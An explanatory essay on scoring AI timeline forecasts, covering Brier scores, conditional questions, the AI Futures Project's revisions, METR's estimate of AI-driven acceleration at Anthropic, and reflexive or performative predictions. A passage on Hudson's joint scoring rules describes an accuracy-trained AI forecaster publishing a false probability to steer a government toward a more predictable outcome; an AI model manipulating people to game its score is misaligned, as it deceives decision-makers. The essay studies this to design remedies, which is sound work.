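Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

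Forecasters do best under this formula by saying what they think. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q, the expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last part, p(1 − p), because it depends only on how uncertain the event is. The rest is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

### When the condition fails

Forecasting sites usually annul a conditional question if its condition fails, so it doesn't count towards anyone's score. Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If no slowdown occurs and the AI arrives by 2028, the 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16, and the 10% forecast goes untested because its condition failed.

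If a slowdown happens, the 60% forecast should be annulled rather than counted as a miss, so that 60% remains the forecaster's best answer. If it were counted as a miss, a forecaster who gave a slowdown a 30% chance would do best to announce 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. That is the chance that there is no slowdown and the AI arrives, whereas the forecast is meant to give the chance that the AI arrives if there is no slowdown.

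The drawback is that another forecaster who said 60% without a slowdown and 90% with one would also score 0.16, even though the two disagree completely about what would happen with a slowdown. A government considering a slowdown most wants to know about that case.

Scoring the forecast of the condition as well helps a little. If no slowdown happens, the forecaster who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.09, while someone who gave it 80% scores 0.64. But the 10% conditional forecast is still untested.

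Forecasters can get closer to testing a conditional forecast by asking smaller questions that resolve soon. Someone who thinks a slowdown would cut the chance from 60% to 10% probably thinks that progress depends heavily on the computing power companies use for training. They could forecast how much a company's progress would slow if it moved half its chips from training to serving customers. If that forecast proved accurate, it would support the reasoning behind the 10%, though it wouldn't show that the number was right.

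Everyone also has to agree beforehand on what counts as a substantial slowdown. If only pauses of six months or more count, a five-month pause won't, even though it might delay the AI past the deadline. Any cutoff can exclude a pause like this, so forecasters may prefer to give separate probabilities for pauses of different lengths. They should also name someone outside the group to decide which case applies.

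### The most likely year and the median

The AI Futures Project best shows how this works in practice because it has published and revised its forecasts so often. When it released *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028, meaning he thought there was a 50% chance it would happen by then.

The most likely year for an event can easily differ from the median year. Suppose someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2028, because the chance that the event has happened is only 35% by the end of 2027 and reaches 55% by the end of 2028.

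Astral Codex Ten explains that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, and that they kept the original year partly because changing it would have been annoying. The other team members had later medians. The post suggests treating the story as roughly an 80th percentile scenario for speed, so about four in five futures would be slower. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, people will say *AI 2027* was wrong, even though the team thought a later date was more likely.

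The same confusion made a later revision look bigger than it was. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) moved their forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later. Several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's output, and some attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project objected, but admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

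Most of the December change came from a new model rather than new evidence. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Within a year, they found that this assumption needed more revision than any other.

### Grading a story

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue exceeded the prediction of $18 billion, reaching about $20 billion.

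The 65% depends a good deal on how the graders combined their results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating. If they had weighted every prediction equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. The scenario's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and from about mid-2027 to mid-2028 at 84%.

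An error in the original forecast's published graph also made one of the grades ambiguous. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph. Readers might reasonably hold forecasters to the graph they published.

A story can also match events for the wrong reasons. In *AI 2027* the AI companies grow rich and their AI speeds up research, which leads to superintelligence. Revenue beat the prediction in 2025, but in a randomised trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Customers paid for chatbots and coding assistants whether or not these sped up AI research, so the revenue was weak evidence for the research speedup that leads to superintelligence in the story.

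Other predictions were too easy to provide much evidence. The group admits that its description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when *AI 2027* came out. Suppose a prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if AI is heading for a takeoff and an 80% chance if it isn't. A reader who starts at 50% should raise the chance of a takeoff only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, when the prediction succeeds. Ten such successes would bring it to 76% if they were independent, but they usually aren't, because one year of fast AI progress can make all ten come true.

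The grading showed whether the group's numbers were roughly right, and it found some clear misses. For instance, the scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was about zero to two months. The grading couldn't show whether the takeoff would happen, and the graders said they would probably still be unsure at the end of 2026.

### Three revisions in 2026

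In April the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts again (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI that programs so well that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Newly tested models were continuing a fast trend, so Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months, rather than every 5.5.

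Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of task AI can manage doubles every four months, going from one-year tasks to three-year tasks would take about six months. On that simple calculation, this change in judgement accounts for roughly a third of his 18-month revision.

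In August, the AI Futures Project added two new ways of forecasting coding automation, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. The median forecasts barely changed. The group also admitted that it had never been clear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for the chance that governments would slow AI down. The supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. The group said that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI developed as fast as was technically feasible.

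In November the assumption changed to "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the forecast moved much earlier. Every author now thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Forecast | What moved it | Assumption about a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
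| April 2025 | The group's first detailed timelines models | Unclear |
| December 2025 | A new model with less speedup from AI before full coding automation | Unclear |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks, and a lower bar for automation | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Little change; new methods gave similar answers | As fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | Mainly METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

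Anyone scoring the first three forecasts would have to guess whether a slowdown voided them. The August wording is clear, but its condition is so strict that it may never be met. Meta says it delayed its Muse AI by months for safety, which, read literally, is already slower than technically feasible. The November wording allows small delays but doesn't define "small". These problems haven't mattered much so far because nobody has slowed the whole industry. They could matter a great deal in 2027, since the same forecasters are urging companies to pause.

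"Likely" is also hard to score. The group did give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If it does, a forecaster who said 65% will score 0.12 and one who said 35% will score 0.42. If it doesn't, the scores will be reversed.

### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The November revision relies heavily on one report, for which four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined internal test scores, computing power and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

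METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI caused perhaps 80% of it. If progress is 90% faster than before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues also use 1.7, and calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the same measure was behind.

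Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November 2026. If we treat that as a forecast of 4% and the event happened, the Brier score is 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. But it isn't certain that the event happened, so Kokotajlo may have been less wrong than he thinks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the total speedup is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the speedup from AI is only about 1.3.

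Outsiders can't easily check the evidence behind this forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and which conclusions depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The forecast deserves some caution because it changed this much on evidence that few people can see.

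Even a numerical signpost can be hard to apply. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had said it would have stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said its models hadn't reached that threshold. Two months later, METR's best estimate of the speedup was 1.9 times from all causes, or about 1.7 from AI alone, and the uncertainty range included 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. A company that wants to be safe should act when the upper end of the range reaches the threshold, and it should say beforehand that it will.

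### Ramez Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are relying on the wrong data. Benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, 2026) instead uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. At Google, the AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, it had the same success rate on tasks that would take a person 16 minutes. Naam raised OpenAI's own figure to account for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

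Benchmark estimates are 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. For OpenAI, that is the difference between 15 minutes and a full working day.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, AI would reach today's benchmark level at real work in about 20 months, and the forecasts would be wrong only in being late. But Naam also found that the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the gap will keep growing and the forecasts could be wrong by many years. Five months is a short time to judge a trend, but some of the evidence on the other side also covers a short period.

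Naam's data weaken METR's estimate less than they weaken forecasts based on task length. A researcher can work much faster with AI that handles hundreds of 16-minute tasks a day, even if it usually fails at a whole project. But METR's main evidence also came from benchmarks, so it could overstate how much progress matters outside them. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

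Both sides could agree to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete inside AI companies. If AI is on course to replace AI researchers in 2027, it should start succeeding at much longer tasks there within months. Naam wants every company to publish these figures, as OpenAI now does.

### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as AI that matches or exceeds the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to turn this into a prediction that could be proved false.

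Greenblatt inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI would be able to run AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields, and do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The test concerns what AI is able to do, so Anthropic couldn't blame a failure on laws that stopped companies from using it. But the test has no rule for cases where someone slows down AI development.

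Anthropic never gave a probability, so Greenblatt assumed one of about 50%. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, while other statements by Anthropic's leaders sound more like 25%. His own forecast was 6%. The 50% assumed for Anthropic will score 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Greenblatt's 6% will score 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

To avoid waiting until 2027, Greenblatt also worked backwards to earlier milestones that Anthropic's prediction seemed to require. He took the timeline in *AI 2027* and compressed it to 60% of its length:

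| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually succeeds at tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually succeeds at two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually succeeds at tasks of many months, and at 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | Larger still | Does virtually all research engineering |

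The evidence from late 2026 conflicts. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, well above the September milestone. Naam's figure of 80% success on 16-minute tasks is far below it. The two figures come from different companies, and the productivity figure is based partly on informal Slack polls. Such self-reports can also be badly wrong, as in METR's earlier trial, where programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

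Greenblatt had expected progress to be slower, too. According to Zvi, he forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's estimate is therefore evidence against Greenblatt's view of 2026, while the task data are evidence against Anthropic's. The July 2027 test may still be needed to decide between them.

A forecasting question can be easy to score but not very useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thinks this didn't happen, but he also considers it a poor measure, because AI can write most of the lines without making anyone much more productive.

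### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding better forecasting questions. An expert starts with a distant outcome, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and names an earlier event that would greatly change their estimate of its probability. They then name another such event for the case where the first one happens, and another for the case where it doesn't. The Institute calls the resulting branching diagram a conditional tree.

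A question is informative if its answer would move the final forecast a lot and if the answer isn't already obvious. For a yes-or-no question A, the amount by which learning the answer should improve the Brier score of a forecast of O is:

P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × (P(O given A) − P(O given not A))²

In the example with a 30% chance of a slowdown, the expected improvement is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.6)², or about 0.053. The forecaster expects a score of 0.248 before learning whether there will be a slowdown and 0.195 afterwards. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that some benchmark record will be broken next year, and that a new record would move the forecast to 47%, while no new record would move it to 43%. The expected improvement from learning this is 0.0004, so the question about the slowdown is more than 100 times as useful.

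For a study published in 2024, the Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and collected 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their forecast of extinction. The average collected question due to resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

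This large difference suggests that people on forecasting sites spend much of their time on questions that would hardly change anyone's mind. But the group had only eight people, and they were predicting their own reactions. Someone who says an event would triple their estimate of the risk may find reasons not to change it when the event happens. Nobody can score the final forecast before 2100, either.

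### Panels, paired questions and clusters

Since 2025 the Institute has also run a panel of more than 300 experts, including AI scientists, economists and AI company employees. They answer new questions every month, and the Institute plans to continue for three years. In the first results, the experts put the chance of very rapid progress by 2030 at about 23% on average, and the chance of slow progress at about 28%. These forecasts are unconditional, so if the 23% falls next year, readers won't know whether the experts have changed their minds about AI or about governments unless the Institute asks about both.

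The forecasting site Metaculus asks people for two probabilities of the same event, one if a condition holds and one if it doesn't. Once the condition is settled, the site annuls the forecast for the case that didn't happen. Readers can also check a pair of forecasts against the site's ordinary questions about the event and the condition. For example, probabilities of 60% without a slowdown, 10% with one and 45% overall imply a 30% chance of a slowdown. If the forecast on the separate slowdown question were 15%, at least one of the four numbers would have to be wrong.

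Metaculus uses a score based on logarithms instead of the Brier score, which is convenient for conditional questions. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of no slowdown and then a 60% chance of arrival gets credit for the logarithm of each, and the two add up to the logarithm of 42%, the chance of both together:

log 0.7 + log 0.6 = log 0.42

The 10% forecast for a slowdown drops out whether the site scores the story as a whole or in steps, so the choice makes no difference.

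In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed connecting forecasting questions to scenarios. Planners would describe several possible futures, then work backwards from each to a cluster of questions that forecasters could answer within a year or so. Together, the answers could show which future was becoming more likely, though no single answer would settle it.

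A planner might use a cluster like this to compare a future where AI research takes off by 2028 with one where progress is steady. The probabilities are only illustrative:

| By mid-2027, will ... | Chance of yes if research takes off | Chance of yes if progress is steady |
|---|---|---|
| an independent group find progress at a leading company at 2.5 times its old pace? | 60% | 15% |
| AI succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks inside OpenAI? | 50% | 20% |
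| a leading AI company double its revenue in a year? | 80% | 70% |

A planner who starts at 50% would raise the estimated chance of a takeoff to about 92% if all three answers are yes, and lower it to 16% if all three are no. If only the question about two-hour tasks comes out no, as Naam would expect, the estimate is 74%. The answer to the revenue question barely changes the estimate, although it would probably get the most attention in the news.

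These figures hold only if the answers are independent within each future. They probably aren't, since one very good model could make all the answers yes, so the planner should update somewhat less than calculated. By mid-2027, Brier scores can show who forecast the answers best, but not whether the planner chose the right questions. That depends on the probabilities in the table, which are a matter of judgement.

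The cluster also needs a question about whether companies or governments have slowed AI down. Otherwise, three "no" answers would look like evidence that the technology was difficult, when people might have decided to wait.

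## Forecasts that change what they forecast

People might also decide to wait because of the forecasts themselves. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of what it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if publication makes the outcome more likely, and self-defeating if less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video site that expects someone to like a video displays it prominently, so the person is more likely to watch it. A traffic app that expects a road to be clear sends drivers there, and they fill it. President Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may also have been self-defeating.

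AI forecasts can speed up or slow down the development they predict. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented researchers, which may speed up development, but also give regulators a reason to treat the matter as urgent. Pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment or make people complacent. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. If its story of a disastrous race persuades a government to slow down, its dates will turn out wrong because the warning worked. But a reader could also conclude that America has to race harder. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

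### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year. Ten years later he changed his estimate to every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how this observation became the industry's plan. By 1994 the American chipmakers' trade association was using Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmap. A chipmaker needs its suppliers to have machines and materials ready when it needs them, and a shared forecast gave all of them the same dates to work towards. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that didn't keep up with the predicted pace would fall behind its competitors.

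Belief in the forecast wasn't enough, however, because engineers still had to find a way to make each new generation of chips, and sometimes they couldn't. In the mid-2000s overheating largely stopped processors' clock speeds from rising, although companies had planned for much faster ones. It is also hard to know how much of the doubling the forecast caused, because we can't observe how the chip industry would have developed without Moore's law.

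A forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 could similarly make that date more likely, because a company that expects its rivals to have them by then has a strong reason to buy more chips now. Safety researchers and regulators can also plan around a shared date. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. People who agree on a year may have got it from each other.

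### When a published forecast can still be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. A forecaster could try to allow for this reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast.

Two papers in 1954 showed that these corrections can come to an end. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of prices, and Herbert Simon studied forecasts of elections. Let p be the published probability of an outcome, and let R(p) be its true chance after people have reacted. A forecast is consistent with its own effect if:

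R(p) = p

If R is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, at least one consistent forecast exists. The difference R(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive when p is 1, because no probability is above 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is a consistent forecast.

Suppose that forecasts of transformative AI by 2028 alarm governments, so that publishing p makes the true chance 0.6 − 0.5p. The consistent forecast solves:

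p = 0.6 − 0.5p, so p = 0.6/1.5 = 40%

A forecaster who published 60% would bring the chance down to 30%. Publishing 30% would make it 45%, and publishing 45% would make it 37.5%. Each revision is half as far from 40% as the one before, so the forecasts would converge on 40%.

Now suppose that forecasts mainly excite investors, and publishing p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.7p. Then:

p = 0.2 + 0.7p, so p = 0.2/0.3 = about 67%

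In this example, publishing 90% makes the true chance 83%, and publishing 40% makes it 48%. Both forecasters would look fairly accurate, even though the first forecast made the AI far more likely to arrive than the second did. The forecaster who published 60% and alarmed governments would look badly wrong, because the true chance fell to 30%. Forecasters whose predictions fulfil themselves therefore get better track records than those whose warnings work.

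The theorem fails if the reaction to a forecast jumps. Suppose the chance of an outcome is 70%, but publishing any forecast of 50% or more triggers a ban that cuts the chance to 10%. Publishing 70% then makes the true chance 10%, while publishing 10% leaves it at 70%. Any other forecast also leads to one of these two chances, so no forecast matches the chance it produces.

Governments rarely react so mechanically. If the chance of a ban instead rose steadily from 0% for a forecast of 45% to 100% for a forecast of 55%, the reaction would be continuous and a forecast of 48.6% would be consistent. But the forecaster would struggle to find it. Someone who started at 46% and kept publishing the latest true chance would go to 64%, then 10%, then 70%, and would then alternate between 10% and 70% forever.

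Finding a consistent forecast also requires knowing how people will react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know how much people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 result is still a good answer to Morgenstern's claim that the problem is hopeless, but it doesn't show how people would react to forecasts about AI.

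A situation can also have several possible forecasts that would each come true if people believed them. If everyone expects a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but it may well survive if everyone expects it to. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers avoiding traffic are hermits. AI companies that race because they expect their rivals to race are trackers, so either a forecast of a race or a forecast of restraint might come true if the companies trusted it, and the forecaster would be partly choosing the outcome.

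### Publishing both branches

In the example with the ban, a forecaster can avoid the contradiction by publishing two forecasts, 70% without a ban and 10% with one. Both remain correct whatever the government does, as long as publishing them affects the AI only by affecting the ban. If publishing the 70% forecast also attracted investors, the forecaster would have to allow for that, as in the example where the consistent forecast was 67%.

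The two numbers can still influence whether there is a ban, because a gap of 60 percentage points is a strong reason to act. Forecasters usually want this influence, since they advise governments to help them choose. But the forecast of whether the ban will pass is still reflexive, because legislators may support a bill when they hear that it will probably pass, or stop campaigning for it when they hear that it won't.

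A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may have a reason to prefer a ban. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 without a ban and 0.09 with one, and lower is better. Like the expert who lied about developer B, the forecaster could publish 95% instead of 70% for the future without a ban and frighten the government into a ban. The 95% would then never be scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes this as a general danger of asking powerful AIs for conditional forecasts. Conditioning on the decision removes the original feedback, but an AI trained to be accurate can steer people towards whichever option is most predictable.

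Random decisions are one remedy, though few governments could accept them. Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and scoring each against the others. With two, each forecaster's final score is their own score minus their rival's. A more predictable world would raise both scores equally, so neither gains by bringing it about. Suppose one publishes 95% for the future without a ban and the other honestly publishes 70%. If the government goes by the more reassuring figure and decides against a ban, the honest forecaster can expect the higher score.

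Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment support this solution. But a government might not want to rely on the more reassuring of two forecasts when the danger is catastrophic. Hudson's other version, which averages the two forecasts, seems more realistic. The main proofs also assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. Chen and colleagues' proofs share the second assumption.

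### Performative prediction and the reward for certainty

Machine learning researchers call the same feedback performative prediction, after the 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. When a company trains a model to predict what customers will do and acts on the predictions, it changes their behaviour and so the data for the next model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining reaches such a model under certain conditions, including that people don't react too strongly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to a broad class of methods that learn continuously. However, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. A company can make its predictions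 more accurate by learning what people want, or by steering them towards what it predicted.

Scoring rules can reward steering. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the usual rules sometimes favour an inconsistent forecast even when exactly one consistent forecast exists. The example with the excited investors, where publishing p makes the true chance 0.2 + 0.7p, shows how large the temptation can be:

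| Published forecast | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48% | 0.256 |
| 67% (consistent) | 67% | 0.222 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.146 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.100 |

The forecaster gets the best score by announcing that the AI is certain to arrive. The announcement is false, but it raises the chance to 90%, and near-certain events are easier to forecast. In the example with the alarmed governments, the best-scoring forecast is 42.5%, only slightly above the consistent 40%. So a forecaster has a much stronger incentive to call AI inevitable if doing so helps bring it about.

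### Does talk of inevitability bring AI about?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability". Companies tell investors that AGI is close, and investors pay for the chips and data centres that the companies need to keep going. The belief that another company will build AGI anyway makes restraint look pointless and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. In the institute's view, even warnings of extinction help the industry, because they portray AI as all-powerful and encourage the United States to race China.

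The claim about investment is the most convincing part. Training a leading AI is very expensive, and investors will pay more for it if they expect enormous profits. But funding doesn't guarantee that a forecast will come true. The AI Now Institute itself gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative, a military programme to develop "machines that think". The American government spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, partly because it feared Japan would dominate AI. The forecasts brought in the money, but the programme failed to produce the machines.

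The Institute also argued that AI was far weaker than companies claimed. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That argument is less convincing now that METR estimates AI is substantially speeding up AI research. But talk of inevitability matters more if the technology works, because the extra money such talk attracts is then more likely to produce the technology.

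One reply is that analysts must be free to publish accurate warnings that sound alarming. Suppose an analyst believes that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 but publishes 30% to avoid feeding the hype. A city that should prepare at any chance above 50% would then fail to prepare. If readers discovered that analysts were adjusting their numbers for effect, they would also have good reason to ignore the next warning. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. Warnings may have helped AI companies raise money, but the politicians who want to ban superintelligence are presumably responding to some of the same warnings.

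This argument justifies saying that AI is dangerous or likely to arrive soon, but it does little to justify calling it inevitable. A forecast of "70% without a ban and 10% with one" is alarming enough, and readers can see from it that a ban would help. Forecasters can't control how newspapers shorten the forecast, but they can at least keep the condition in their own headline.

### How audiences respond to forecasts

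Some of the best evidence on whether confident forecasts discourage people comes from elections. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw that a candidate would get 55% of the vote, while others saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning. On average, the first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, and the second expected 64.6%, a landslide. But about 93% in both groups said they would vote.

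Saying that you would vote is free, so Westwood and colleagues also ran a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and put them in teams. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chances, and each player gained $2 if the team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4% when the forecast moved 20 percentage points away from even odds, and by 6.9% when it moved 40 points. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on whether the player's team was ahead or behind, so expecting defeat seems to have discouraged people about as much as expecting victory.

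Critics doubted that this happens in real elections. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen found no significant effect of such forecasts on whether people intended to vote. The statistician Andrew Gelman, reviewing the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), thought their data were too noisy to rule out an effect, but said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election. Real voters do seem to stay at home when they learn that the result is nearly settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study which found that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people there voted after exit polls were released.

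The closest experiment on AI found much smaller effects. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They told three groups that experts expected transformative AI to take many jobs by 2026, 2030 and 2060 respectively, and gave a control group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the forecasts, taken together, made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change their support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income.

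Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than the forecasts with earlier dates. If so, a forecast can be too alarming to have much effect, even if it is right. But the survey is more than two and a half years old, and a forecast of transformative AI within a year or two may be easier to believe now.

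Other descriptions of AI can change what policies people support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which a positive account of AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. The experiment did not test claims about whether anyone could stop AI.

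People can also expect something without accepting it. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. About half expected AI to develop fast with minimal safeguards, yet 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until someone proves it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The Institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of questions may have affected the answers. The survey can't show whether that share would have been higher if fewer people had expected fast development.

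Direct evidence about the effect of the word "inevitable" is therefore limited. Menon and Zhang varied the date of AI's arrival, but didn't tell participants whether people could prevent it. A better experiment would give everyone the same date and probability, tell only some of them that a law could change the outcome, and then ask them all to do something that takes effort, such as writing to their representative. The task should take effort because the voting experiments found an effect only when voting had a cost.

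Surveys of the public reveal little about how the people who matter most to the AI Now Institute's argument react to talk of inevitability. If such talk speeds up AI, it probably does so mainly by influencing a few hundred investors, executives and officials.
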